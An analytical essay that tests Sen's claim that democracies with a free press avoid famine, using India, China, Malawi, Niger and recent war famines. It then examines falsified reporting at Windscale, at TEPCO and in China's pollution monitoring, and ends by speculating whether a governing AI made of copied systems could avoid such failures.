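Sen (1987), in *Africa and India*, gives two reasons why a free press helps prevent famine. Newspapers alert the government early that people are going hungry (the information effect). They also alert the public, so a government that does nothing risks embarrassment and perhaps defeat at the next election (the incentive effect). The incentive effect depends on elections and opposition parties as well as newspapers. In India, opposition parties usually began to press for relief after newspapers had reported hunger.

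A small model with invented numbers shows how the two effects differ. Suppose a government cares only about staying in power. Let *q* be its estimate of the probability that a famine is under way, *L* the political damage a famine would do to it, and *C* the cost of relief. The government sends relief when *qL* is greater than *C*.

Suppose famine relief costs 10, and a dictator would lose 20 if he let people starve. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that people are starving, his expected loss from doing nothing is 6, which is less than 10, so he does nothing. If newspaper reports convince him that people are starving, the expected loss rises to 20 and he acts. An elected government that would lose 100 acts without waiting for proof, because at a 30 percent chance its expected loss is already 30. But if the people starving have so little political weight that the government would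 lose only 5, it does nothing even when it is certain that they are starving.

### China and India

Sen's main evidence is the contrast between China and India. India had no famine on the scale of Bengal's after independence in 1947, although droughts and floods threatened to cause several. Sen's *Food and Freedom* (1987) uses an estimate of 29.5 million deaths for China's famine of 1958–61, the largest on record, and reports that life expectancy there fell at one point to the mid-twenties. In his 1982 essay, Sen wrote that even a fraction as many deaths in India would have caused uproar in newspapers and parliament and almost certainly forced the government to resign.

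According to Hamilton's *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had major famines*, Sen finds both effects missing in China. False harvest reports led the authorities to believe they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did, and no opposition could punish the government for its policies. Sen notes that when Mao praised democracy in 1962, he valued it only as a source of information.

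The grain shipments of 1959 and 1960 support the information effect, since Beijing no longer took less grain from provinces with bad harvests. But the incentive effect probably mattered as well, because after the Lushan meeting Mao had heard enough to order an investigation and nobody could make him do it.

The comparison between India and China is weaker than it looks, because the two countries differed in much more than their politics. India never forced its farmers into communes, and private traders could still move grain to hungry districts. An elected parliament might have stopped the Great Leap from starting, but Sen describes a different protection, in which the press and the opposition force a government to send relief. China had also managed to provide relief in 1954 under the same ruling party and without a free press.

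India's history is also less clear-cut than Sen suggests when he writes that famines ended abruptly with democracy. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), by the famine scholar Alex de Waal, plots Indian famines since 1900 and marks none between 1906 and 1943, when India was still a British colony. The 1943 Bengal famine came during a war, with the Japanese army in neighbouring Burma. Some of the improvement after 1947 may therefore have come from peace and from relief methods the British had already developed.

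### The hunger that India tolerated

Sen does not claim that democracy ended hunger in India. In 1982 he estimated that at least a third of the rural population regularly went to bed hungry, and wrote that "persistent orderly hunger does not upset the system". Five years later he compared the two countries' figures for 1985:

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head (US dollars) | 310 | 270 |
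| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 69 | 56 |
| Deaths before age five per 1,000 children | 50 | 158 |

He put India's excess "normal" mortality that year at 3.8 million deaths. At that rate, India would have as many excess deaths in less than eight years as China had in the whole famine, or in four and a half years using a lower estimate of 17 million famine deaths. Applying that rate to earlier decades would overstate the total, because the gap between the two countries was much smaller in the early 1950s, when both had a life expectancy of a little over 40.

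Sen argues that starvation deaths make news even when they are few, while chronic hunger looks the same from year to year, so a government can neglect it without much political risk. If he is right, a free press and elections protect people mainly from sudden disasters.

### How India prevented famine with less food

India did not avoid famine by growing much more food. In 1983 it had 2,115 calories available per person per day, slightly less than Ethiopia, which suffered a huge famine the following year. Sen also uses Drèze's figures to compare the cereals available in two threatened Indian states with those in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, during its famine of the early 1970s. Converted into kilograms per person per year, they are:

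| Region and year | Grown | Available after trade and aid |
|---|---|---|
| Sahel, 1972 | 137 | 138 |
| Sahel, 1973 | 142 | 155 |
| Bihar, 1967 | 64 | 82 |
| Maharashtra, 1973 | 49 | 84 |

People in Maharashtra had little more than half as much grain as people in the Sahel, yet Sen counts the state as a success. Its government paid cash wages to nearly five million people on public works such as wells and roads. When a drought destroys the harvest, farm labourers lose their wages before the shops run out of food. Traders may then take grain out of the district to places where people can pay more, as happened in Ireland in the 1840s. Relief wages let the labourers buy grain, which gives traders a reason to bring it in. In Maharashtra, the wages also shifted food from richer people to poorer ones.

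Officials do not have to find out who is hungry, because few people will do hard labour for a low wage unless they need the money. This is useful where local reports are unreliable. But the sick and disabled cannot do the work, so they need another kind of help.

The British had set out much of this in the Famine Codes of the 1880s. The codes worked when officials used them, but officials often acted late. In 1943 the governor of Bengal did not declare a famine, so that he would not have to provide the relief the code required. Sen argues that after independence, newspapers and opposition parties put pressure on officials to act, which had been lacking before.

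### Testing the claim on many places

All Indian states hold elections, so comparing them can help separate the effect of newspapers from that of elections. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that, between 1958 and 1992, the governments of states with more developed newspapers did more to protect people in a crisis. This supports Sen's view that elections work better when voters are informed. It does not show which of his two effects was responsible, because newspapers inform both ministers and voters.

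Literacy complicates the result because, as Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) points out in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, newspapers do well where many people can read. Kerala, the most literate Indian state, also had unusually good schools, health care and land reform. Readers there may also have been better at demanding help by means other than newspapers.

Economists have also compared famine deaths in 102 low- and middle-income countries between 1972 and 2006, using 2,905 yearly observations. They measured democracy on a seven-point scale of political rights, and chose a statistical model suited to counts that are usually zero and occasionally enormous. In simplified form, it is:

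expected deaths = exp(*a* + *bD* + other factors)

*D* is the democracy score. If *b* were −0.5, for example, each extra point would reduce expected deaths by about 39 percent. The actual estimate of *b* was negative and highly significant. The amount of food available per person made no consistent difference, which fits Sen's argument that famine depends on who can get food.

In the same comparison, fewer people died where governments were less corrupt and more effective, in democracies and autocracies alike. That part used fewer than 480 observations, because the data on corruption and effectiveness began only in 1996. The economists concluded that democracy is probably enough to prevent famine, although not strictly necessary. This goes beyond their evidence, since a lower average number of deaths does not mean there were no famines.

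Rubin, a political scientist, did a similar comparison with different measures of famine and found no systematic link between democracy and whether a famine occurred. Both results could be right if poor democracies have famines about as often as other poor countries but stop them sooner, so that fewer people die.

De Waal's data fit this possibility. He compares famines with each country's score for freedom of expression, which runs from 0 to 1. Among the countries he examines most closely, the 1988 famine in southern Sudan was the only one at a score of 0.5 or above that killed at least 100,000 people. The largest famines, such as those in China and North Korea, happened where expression was much less free. But de Waal's charts do not control for wealth or war, and he looked for explanations of the exceptions after identifying them.

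An analysis from the World Peace Foundation counts 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen occurred in autocracies without meaningful elections, eight in autocracies that held unfair ones, and one, in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, in an electoral democracy. The published summary does not give the number of years African countries spent under each kind of government, which we would need to judge how strong this evidence is. If autocracies made up 90 percent of those years, we would expect about 20 of the 22 famines to occur in autocracies by chance, close to the actual 21. If they made up 75 percent, we would expect only 16 or 17. The analysis also does not count Malawi in 2002 or Niger in 2005 as famines in democracies, although other researchers do.

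### Bihar and Maharashtra

In his 1987 lecture, Sen names Bihar, in northern India, among the places where relief work averted a famine in 1967. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that a famine did take place there. The official death rate in 1967 was 13.9 per 1,000 people, compared with a normal rate of about 10. Bihar had roughly 50 million people, so the difference would mean almost 200,000 extra deaths. One survey found that in the worst-affected areas labourers were eating 1,210 calories a day, while farmers with land ate 1,840.

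The death rates are uncertain. If officials recorded deaths more carefully once the crisis was in the news, better records account for part of the recorded increase, as they did for Soviet infant mortality. But the surveys of what people ate do not depend on death registers. Drèze, who admired India's relief system, wrote that there was little evidence for the self-congratulation about Bihar.

The political scientist Paul Brass argued that democracy may have delayed the response. The harvest failed shortly before an election, which gave the ruling Congress party a reason not to admit that people were starving. Congress lost control of the state in that election, and the new government declared a famine on 20 April 1967.

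Maharashtra is a better example for Sen. Its grain harvest in 1973 was even smaller than Bihar's in 1967, and it organised far more relief. De Waal still lists the crisis as a famine in his data. He suggests that India was then moving towards the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and censored the press. But the Emergency began in June 1975, two years after the worst of the drought, so it does little to explain deaths in 1973. The Maharashtra case suggests that a democracy can keep a famine small without preventing every death.

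### Malawi

Malawi had held two multiparty elections before its 2002 famine. Independent observers judged the second, in 1999, substantially free and fair. The country had a lively private press, although the government controlled the main radio stations and the only television channel. Floods in February and March 2001 cut the maize harvest by around 30 percent, and prices later rose steeply.

Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to 85,000. The highest come from local surveys, one of which recorded 122 hunger-related deaths among 19,752 people. If the same proportion had died throughout Malawi, which had about 11 million people, the toll would have been some 68,000. Some of these people would have died anyway, so the number of excess deaths would be lower. Rubin concludes that the famine killed thousands.

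The government knew about the crisis and was concerned about it. In August 2001 its agriculture minister asked foreign donors for food aid. A former deputy minister worried that voters would punish the government in 2004 if it handled the crisis badly. Sen's two effects therefore seem to have worked, at least in part.

Malawi lacked money and grain. Aid paid for more than 40 percent of its budget. Donors had advised the government to cut its grain reserve from 175,000 tonnes to about 60,000 and use the proceeds to repay debt. By the summer of 2001 the whole reserve was gone, and well-connected people had allegedly bought much of it cheaply and resold it at a large profit. Donors who suspected corruption then withheld funds, and the International Monetary Fund alone withheld 47 million dollars.

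Corrupted feedback also played a part. The government and the American aid agency USAID had been encouraging farmers to grow cassava instead of relying on maize, and both wanted the policy to succeed. The agriculture ministry reported very large cassava harvests. As late as January 2002, USAID's famine warning service used these figures to report that Malawi had a food surplus. But cassava prices were rising along with maize prices, which would not have happened if cassava had been plentiful. The donors could have checked the false reports against market prices, which Beijing could not do in 1959, but they trusted the reports.

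Malawi had escaped famine ten years earlier under the dictator Hastings Banda, after an even worse harvest. Rubin attributes this to the donors:

| | 1992 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize imports (tonnes) | 347,000 | 10,000 |
| Cereal food aid (tonnes) | 234,000 | 48,000 |

Malawians could vote out their own government but not the IMF or the European Union. When most of the money for relief comes from abroad, elections put pressure on a government that cannot pay for the relief itself.

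### Niger

In 2005 Niger's elected president, Mamadou Tandja, denied that there was a famine and told the BBC that his people looked well fed. Rubin, in *The Niger Famine*, applies a widely used famine scale and concludes that there was one. He attributes it to people being able to buy less food with what they had to sell, rather than to a collapse in food production. That explanation supports Sen's earlier work on why people starve, but a famine under an elected president contradicts his claim about democracy.

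Tandja had plenty of information, since aid agencies and foreign journalists were reporting the crisis. Political scientists have suggested that the victims had too little political influence for the government to feel threatened. In terms of the model, *q* was close to 1 but *L* was small.

### Is the claim true by definition?

The blogger Daniel (2005) complains in *Sen on famines and democracy* that Sen's claim is "cunningly constructed so as to have no counterexamples". He points out that *Development as Freedom* lists Zimbabwe among the functioning democracies that had avoided famine, although Robert Mugabe's rule there was already harsh and corrupt. If Zimbabwe counts, the standard for democracy is low, and nothing could refute the claim if people respond to a famine in a country like Malawi by denying that it was a functioning democracy.

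Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* comes close to this response. It answers the cases of Malawi and Niger by saying that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies. That may well be true, and new democracies probably have weaker parties and newspapers. But the reply is fair only if it also applies to new democracies that avoided famine, including India in the 1950s.

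A better solution is to use ratings of democracy made for other purposes. Freedom House judged that Malawi's government generally respected press freedom in practice in 2002, the year of the famine. On that basis, Malawi is an exception to the claim in *Development as Freedom*. Whether it is an exception to the version about substantial famines depends on which estimate of the deaths is right and on how many deaths make a famine substantial, a number Sen never gave.

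### Wealth, capacity and political weight

Rich countries rarely have famines, and many of them are democracies, so wealth could explain part of the pattern. Sen answers that India prevented famines while it was still very poor. Democracies also had fewer deaths in the comparison of 102 countries, which left out rich ones.

Daniel uses Sen's reasoning to show that preventing famine can be cheap. A very bad famine threatens perhaps the poorest 10 percent of a population, who may consume only 3 percent of what the country produces. If they have lost half of that, the government can replace it with 1.5 percent of national income. Most governments can afford this, but only if they can raise the money quickly and their officials do not steal it. Malawi's government could not, so prevention depends on a government's ability to act as well as its willingness.

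Such small numbers are a harder problem for Sen, because a group that makes up less than a tenth of the voters can rarely decide an election. Hamilton gives Sen's reply that a famine enrages people who are not hungry, and they protest and try to bring the government down. This worked in India when journalists reported starvation in one district and readers elsewhere demanded action.

Elections and a free press fail to prevent famine when the rest of the country does not care about the victims. In the late 1980s Sudan had competitive elections and a free press, but a severe famine struck the south during a civil war. Southerners had few seats in the National Assembly, and northern newspapers largely ignored them. Something similar happened in 2016 in north-eastern Nigeria, where the government was fighting the armed group Boko Haram and the army controlled journalists' access. Sen's explanation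 therefore holds only if voters who are not starving can learn about those who are and think of them as people their government is supposed to protect. His short statements of the explanation omit this condition.

Some dictatorships have also prevented famine. De Waal cites Kenya in 1984 and China in the first years of Communist rule. This does not contradict Sen, who never argued that only democracies could prevent it. De Waal replies that relief under a dictatorship is "a privilege rather than a right", because people have no way to insist on it. China's government, for example, gave relief in 1954, but nobody could make it do so again in 1959.

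### Famines in war since 2024

Seventeen of the 22 African famines in the World Peace Foundation's count happened during armed conflict, as did the best-known recent famines. In August 2024 the Famine Review Committee, an expert panel that checks evidence of famine for United Nations agencies and aid organisations, confirmed a famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region. In August 2025 it confirmed another in and around Gaza City. Israel's government rejected the finding.

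Sudan fits Sen's claim. It had no elected government, and two armed forces were fighting for control of the country. Neither needed the votes of the people in Zamzam, and knowing that they were hungry would not have been enough to make either force send relief.

Gaza is harder to classify. Israel holds regular elections and has newspapers that criticise its government, but people in Gaza do not vote in those elections. Sen limited his claim to independent countries, which excludes Gaza, just as it excludes Bengal under British rule. De Waal lists Gaza, with Tigray in Ethiopia, among the famines that strike a population the authorities are targeting. On that reading, Gaza supports the incentive effect by showing what can happen when a government does not depend on the people whose food supply it controls. It also shows a limit of Sen's claim, since a country can be a democracy for its own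 citizens and still cause or permit starvation among people it rules or fights.

Journalists and aid agencies had warned of severe hunger in both places for months, so lack of information did not cause these famines. De Waal nevertheless finds that authorities try to stop or manipulate the collection of hunger data almost everywhere warning systems operate. The figures can bring pressure from other governments, which gives authorities a reason to interfere. An army blocking food already knows that people are going without it, so more accurate figures would mainly help outsiders who might force it to let the food through.

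## Does openness or automatic measurement cure false reporting?

Voters and newspapers can punish a government only for what they find out about, and officials can keep outsiders away from a nuclear plant more easily than from a hungry district. In 1957 Britain had regular elections, a strong opposition and a free press, but its government still withheld the full report on the country's worst nuclear accident.

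### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957 staff at Windscale, in north-west England, discovered a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Neutrons gradually store energy in a reactor's graphite, and the operators periodically heated the core to release it. The fire began around the time of one of these releases. The thermometers were placed for normal running and missed the hottest parts of the core, so the fire had probably burned for nearly two days before anyone recognised it. The delay came from a lack of data rather than corrupted feedback, although managers had earlier dismissed warnings from their own staff about more flammable fuel.

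The authorities soon banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, a precaution the Soviet authorities failed to take in time in 1986. A committee led by the physicist William Penney interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and finished its work on 26 October, according to the introduction to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

On 8 November the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. He published what he called a less technical version of Penney's report. It came with an admission from the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, that its instruments had been inadequate, its staff had misjudged the situation and its organisation was weak. Macmillan withheld the original, saying it described a defence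 installation. Two weeks later in the House of Lords, Viscount Stonehaven praised the published version for its frankness and said he found no attempt at whitewashing (Hansard, 1957), though he had no way of comparing it with the original.

The government released the original in January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reported that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after members of the Authority expressed concern about the findings, and that officials had gone to great lengths to recover every copy. Richard Wakeford, a journal editor quoted in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017), explains that Britain was negotiating to resume nuclear co-operation with the United States, and Macmillan feared that the failings described in the report would put the Americans off. But the British had given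 a team of American atomic officials information from the inquiry. If Wakeford is right, Macmillan must have been more worried about American politicians and newspapers than about those officials.

The government said in 1988 that everything in the newly opened files about the causes and effects of the fire was already public (Hansard (1988)). That is partly fair, since the 1957 version had admitted the main failings. But the official report had not mentioned that the fire released polonium, a dangerous radioactive element then used in nuclear weapons. John Urquhart of Newcastle University drew attention to this in *New Scientist* a quarter of a century later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain's nuclear mishap outstripped 3 Mile Island* reports that an official had mentioned the polonium at a United Nations conference in 1958, without saying how much there was. On that basis, a minister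 replied that the release had been public knowledge for 25 years (Hansard (1983)). Yet staff at the National Radiological Protection Board, the government's advisers on radiation, had just published an estimate of the fire's effects on health, reportedly without knowing about the polonium. If so, secrecy between parts of the government misled the people responsible for estimating the number of victims.

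Less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at the Mayak weapons complex in the southern Urals. The Soviet authorities moved 10,000 people out of the area and did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. The full British report on the fire stayed secret for almost as long, but people in Britain knew about the fire within days, and farmers could claim compensation for their milk. They still lacked independent expertise. When a member of Parliament asked for a completely independent committee, Macmillan answered that nearly all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another.

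### TEPCO's two sets of reports

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest electricity company, hid faults that were still present in reactors it was running. Many were cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. Engineers from the American firm General Electric (GE) inspected the reactors for TEPCO and reported in English. TEPCO's findings of September 2002 describe cracks that were in the English reports but not the Japanese ones. In another case, TEPCO told the ministry about the serious cracks in a steam dryer, but left out the others and falsified the date of discovery.

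The company had a reason to hide even harmless cracks. Japan had no agreed standard for how much cracking was safe in an operating reactor, so an honest report could lead to a long and expensive shutdown.

In mid-2000 a GE inspector told what he knew to Japan's industry ministry, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, the ministry apparently co-operated quietly with TEPCO for the next two years and took no public action. One Japanese source in the magazine's article *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* said the ministry did not contact GE until November 2001. GE then supplied copies of inspection documents that TEPCO had destroyed after a year. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* cites a newspaper's claim that the ministry conspired to cover the matter up. The two-year delay is well documented, but a slow and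 timid regulator could also explain it.

The nuclear regulator, by then an agency within the ministry, announced the falsification on 29 August 2002, and TEPCO admitted it the same day (Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*). TEPCO's president resigned, and the company agreed to shut down five reactors for inspection (The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*).

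The 29 suspect reports varied in seriousness. By the regulator's preliminary count, six might involve a failure to meet technical requirements, five involved neglect or falsified results, and four showed a poor attitude to safety. It found no problem with the other 14, which it attributed to differences of opinion between TEPCO and GE. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reports that count, but its headline refers to a worse failure by the regulator, which had revealed who the whistle-blower was. Others in the industry therefore had reason to fear being exposed if they reported problems.

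TEPCO's 2002 admissions were also incomplete. In January 2007 the company acknowledged that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002 to get through compulsory government inspections more easily. By then it was too late to prosecute, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N plants*.

### The dismissal of a statistician

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He accused her of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

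The bureau's method makes some revision inevitable, though large revisions can look suspicious. The bureau surveys a sample of employers and publishes a first estimate before all of them have answered. It then revises the figure twice as late answers arrive, and once a year it corrects the total using tax records that cover nearly all employers. The commissioner does not calculate the numbers. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

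Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticised the bureau, but withdrew the nomination that September. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto, an inflation specialist, joined the bureau in 2015 and was on loan to the White House when Trump chose him. The senators voted on dozens of nominees at once, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what they thought of him.

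Nobody has shown that the bureau has falsified anything since the dismissal. In September 2025 it published a preliminary estimate that there had been 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had reported. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because most of the missing growth came during the previous president's term. Outside checks offer more reassurance, because invented jobs would be missing from the tax records and private payroll companies publish their own employment estimates. Still, McEntarfer's successors know why she lost her post, just as the heads of Soviet statistics knew what had happened to their predecessors, although her penalty was far milder.

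| | Windscale | TEPCO | US jobs figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials or managers hid | The full report on the fire; the amount of polonium released | Cracks in reactors and false inspection data | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown |
| For how long | About 30 years for the report | Up to 30 years for the oldest cases | The bureau published on schedule |
| Who exposed it | An outside researcher, then the routine release of old files | An inspector who worked for a foreign contractor | The president dismissed McEntarfer publicly |

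Corrupted feedback therefore also occurs outside dictatorships. The British and Japanese cases both arose where a single organisation held nearly all the expertise and the government wanted its programme to succeed. But in all three countries outsiders were free to publish what they found, and nobody was sent to a labour camp for reporting a bad result.

### China's automatic air monitors

If people everywhere have reasons to lie, a government might do better to rely on machines. China is an unusually good test of this because it replaced local reports of air pollution with automatic measurements one city at a time.

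Between about 2008 and 2012, Chinese cities reported their number of "blue sky days", when an air pollution index stayed within a set limit. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (ABFER, 2026), a set of economics conference slides, summarises earlier research that found the results bunched around the limit. Soviet factory managers had responded to their plan targets in the same way. From 2013, the central government built about 1,500 automatic stations that sent readings to Beijing in real time.

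Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the readings just before and just after each switch. Real pollution varies with the weather and the season, but it has no reason to jump on the day a city changes its monitors. In simplified form, they estimated:

*P*ₜ = *a* + *J* *D*ₜ + *f*(*t*) + weather + error

Here *P*ₜ is the reported concentration of PM10, particles less than about ten micrometres across. *D*ₜ is 0 before automation and 1 afterwards, and *f*(*t*) is a smooth trend. *J* is the jump at automation that remains after accounting for the trend and the weather.

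Across 654 such comparisons, reported pollution rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the old reports had shown only about 74 percent of the real pollution (100/135). The average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The estimated change was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities, but only 33 cities had a statistically significant increase individually.

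Manipulation explains the jump better than the change of equipment does, though some of the 35 percent may come from new machines giving higher readings than the old ones. A technical difference should affect rich and poor cities alike, but an earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities. It also found more where the air was dirtier, as one would expect if officials there had more to hide.

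The new figures helped the public as well as Beijing. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. People had evidently been underestimating how much protection they needed.

### Cotton in the sampler

Local officials could no longer type in a false number, but they could still interfere with the air that reached the machine. When a monitoring station in Xi'an moved to a new site in early 2016, its head secretly kept a key, and he and others blocked the air intake with cotton. The national monitoring centre noticed during a routine check that the readings were too low. A court convicted seven people the following year.

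In Linfen, a coal city in northern China, people working for the head of the environment bureau interfered with six air-monitoring stations about a hundred times between April 2017 and March 2018, using methods such as covering the intakes and spraying water. A court jailed the bureau head for two years and convicted 15 others.

Both groups were caught partly because a blocked monitor's readings differ from those of nearby monitors, and partly because the central government, which controlled the stations, wanted accurate data. These cases cannot show how common tampering was, since they include only people who were caught. But blocking a sampler takes more risk and effort than changing a figure in an office, and Greenstone and colleagues found that the increase in reported pollution lasted.

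A subtler method is to win over whoever runs the machines. Research discussed in ABFER's slides links a monitoring reform to government purchasing, then to underreporting and its effects on enforcement. It attributes the collusion to relationships formed after the reform rather than to old friendships. A government that installs accurate instruments therefore also has to watch who pays the people who look after them.

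### Growth seen from space

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares countries' official economic growth with changes in the light they give off at night, measured by satellite. The two usually rise together because people light more streets, shops and homes as they become richer. A Becker Friedman Institute summary with the same title describes the satellite data as largely immune to manipulation.

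In simplified form, the test is:

reported growth = (*β* + *γA*) × growth in lights + other factors

*A* measures how authoritarian the country is. If *γ* is zero, the same increase in lights goes with the same reported growth everywhere. Martinez finds that *γ* is positive, so autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in lights. He estimates that they exaggerate annual growth by about 35 percent. An autocracy whose economy grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

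The error compounds when it is repeated every year. After twenty years of 4 percent growth, an economy is about 2.2 times its original size. If the government reports 5.4 percent a year, the economy appears to be nearly 2.9 times its original size, which is about 31 percent too high. Nove's law of equal cheating cannot hold in such a country, because overstating growth every year makes the exaggeration of output larger each year.

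In an earlier draft, Martinez reports that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification do not explain the gap. Economic structure could matter because autocracies may grow in ways that need more or less new lighting, for example by building steelworks rather than opening offices. He also finds that the gap widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. Ordinary differences in lighting seem unlikely to follow the same political timing, although no study can control for everything.

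The method also uses democracies as its standard, so it would miss any exaggeration they all share. The 35 percent figure is an average, so reducing every autocracy's figures by the same proportion would be the same mistake as halving every Chinese province's harvest report. Night lights are better for showing that autocracies as a group exaggerate than for measuring how fast any one of them grew.

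### The reporting system in Wuhan

In 2003, after officials had concealed cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, China began building a system that would let hospitals report infections directly to the national disease control centre in Beijing. It was supposed to stop local officials from delaying bad news. In 2019 the centre's director, Gao Fu, said he was confident that China would not have another outbreak like SARS.

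In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with unexplained pneumonia. The computer link to Beijing worked, but it relied on people to enter the cases. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. Health officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak on 30 December, when two internal notices from Wuhan's health commission leaked online. They sent experts to the city the next day.

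On 31 December Wuhan announced 27 cases. A joint study by Chinese scientists and the World Health Organization later identified 174 people who had fallen ill that month. Some of the other 147 had not yet seen a doctor, and nobody had a test for the new virus, so officials had not necessarily hidden these cases. But for part of January, Wuhan's officials counted patients only if they were connected to a particular seafood market, which made it harder to notice that people were infecting one another. The official total stayed at 41 for most of the week of the provincial legislature's annual meeting.

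People who tried other channels were also at risk. On 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates in a private online chat.

Local concealment accounts for only part of the delay. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. Officials did not clearly warn the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, three days before Wuhan went into lockdown. Between 14 and 20 January, at least some of the country's leading health officials knew enough to warn people and did not. A better reporting system could have informed them earlier, but it could not have made them warn the public.

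### When a sensor helps

In Xi'an and Linfen, the central government owned the monitors and wanted to catch the officials who were distorting the readings. In Wuhan it owned the reporting system too, but the doctors who supplied the information worked for hospitals that had to please local officials. Owning the equipment therefore protected the data only as far as the government could control or check what went into it. Satellites that photograph cities at night need no co-operation from people on the ground, and neither did the Swedish instruments that detected fallout from Chernobyl.

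It is harder for a government to suppress readings from an instrument that outsiders own, but the outsiders can switch it off. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor and began publishing its readings, which were often much worse than the official ones. Chinese officials objected but could not remove it, and the embarrassment helped persuade the government to measure fine particles itself. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped publishing air readings from its embassies and consulates worldwide, citing its budget.

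Accurate readings also have to reach somebody who will act on them. When residents of Chinese cities saw the new pollution figures, they could buy masks without waiting for permission. No one has a comparable duty or reason to respond when satellite pictures suggest that a dictator has exaggerated his country's growth. The parade in Kyiv on 1 May 1986 went ahead even though somebody was measuring radiation in the city that day.

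## Which of these failures could a governing AI avoid?

In Wuhan the computer link to Beijing worked, but the people who entered the cases had to please local officials. An AI system could in principle do their work, their superiors' work and eventually make the decisions in Beijing. A governing AI would be one or more systems with the final say over public decisions, such as how much grain to collect or whether to shut down a reactor.

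No country has a governing AI. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) mentions an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let one of its models make every key decision for a small online shop. The shop made no profit, and some of the model's choices were absurdly bad. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they can do now. But running a country is much harder than running a shop, because a bad policy may take years to show its effects and dissatisfied citizens can't change governments as easily as customers change shops. The case for a governing AI therefore assumes future systems that can do all the mental work people can do.

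### Officials without careers

Soviet and Chinese officials lied largely to protect or advance their careers. If the officials were all copies of one AI system, they might have no careers to protect.

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives an early version of this argument. It concerns emulations, software models that would imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. An employer could save an emulation at one moment, put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software to find out where its loyalties lay. The employer could then make as many copies as it needed, and would replace each with a fresh one after a short period of work, because experience might change its loyalties. Shulman thought a state could staff its whole bureaucracy, army and police this way and use them to enforce a liberal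 constitution or a permanent tyranny.

Companies can also copy and test today's AI systems, though these do not imitate particular brains. A copy that wanted only what the centre wanted would have little reason to inflate its reports, because it would gain nothing from the wages and saved effort that tempt the agent in Harrison's model. Exaggerations would no longer compound as reports moved up, because each level would pass the figure on unchanged.

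The centre might not need the levels between it and the communes. China had some 26,500 communes in 1958. If each had sent in ten pages of harvest records a day, Beijing would have received 265,000 pages a day, far more than its leaders could read. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, a model in 2025 could take in at most a couple of thousand pages at once, so about 130 copies could have read a day's records together. Another copy would still have had to combine their findings, but none of the copies would have gained by inflating the figures.

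Copies could also make the suppression of findings less likely. A copy that did not care about its own survival would lose nothing by reporting an unwelcome census total. If it were replaced for doing so, its replacement would not have learned to be afraid, as Stalin's later heads of statistics had.

A governing AI might not need to keep information secret from parts of its own system. If copies of one system had run all the RBMK stations and pooled what they learned, the copy at Chernobyl would have had the real cause of the Leningrad accident on record. A governing AI with no pride in its past decisions could also be open to outside sources of information, and check its harvest figures against market prices and satellite images.

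The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the same idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, cannot oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and summaries. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai, which would review code, answer customers and negotiate contracts. A central version, "mega-Sundar", would keep absorbing what the copies learned. Patel concludes that the firm would have no principal-agent problem, because every employee would pursue only the firm's profits. He is only 25 percent sure that firms will work roughly like this.

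### Would the copies agree?

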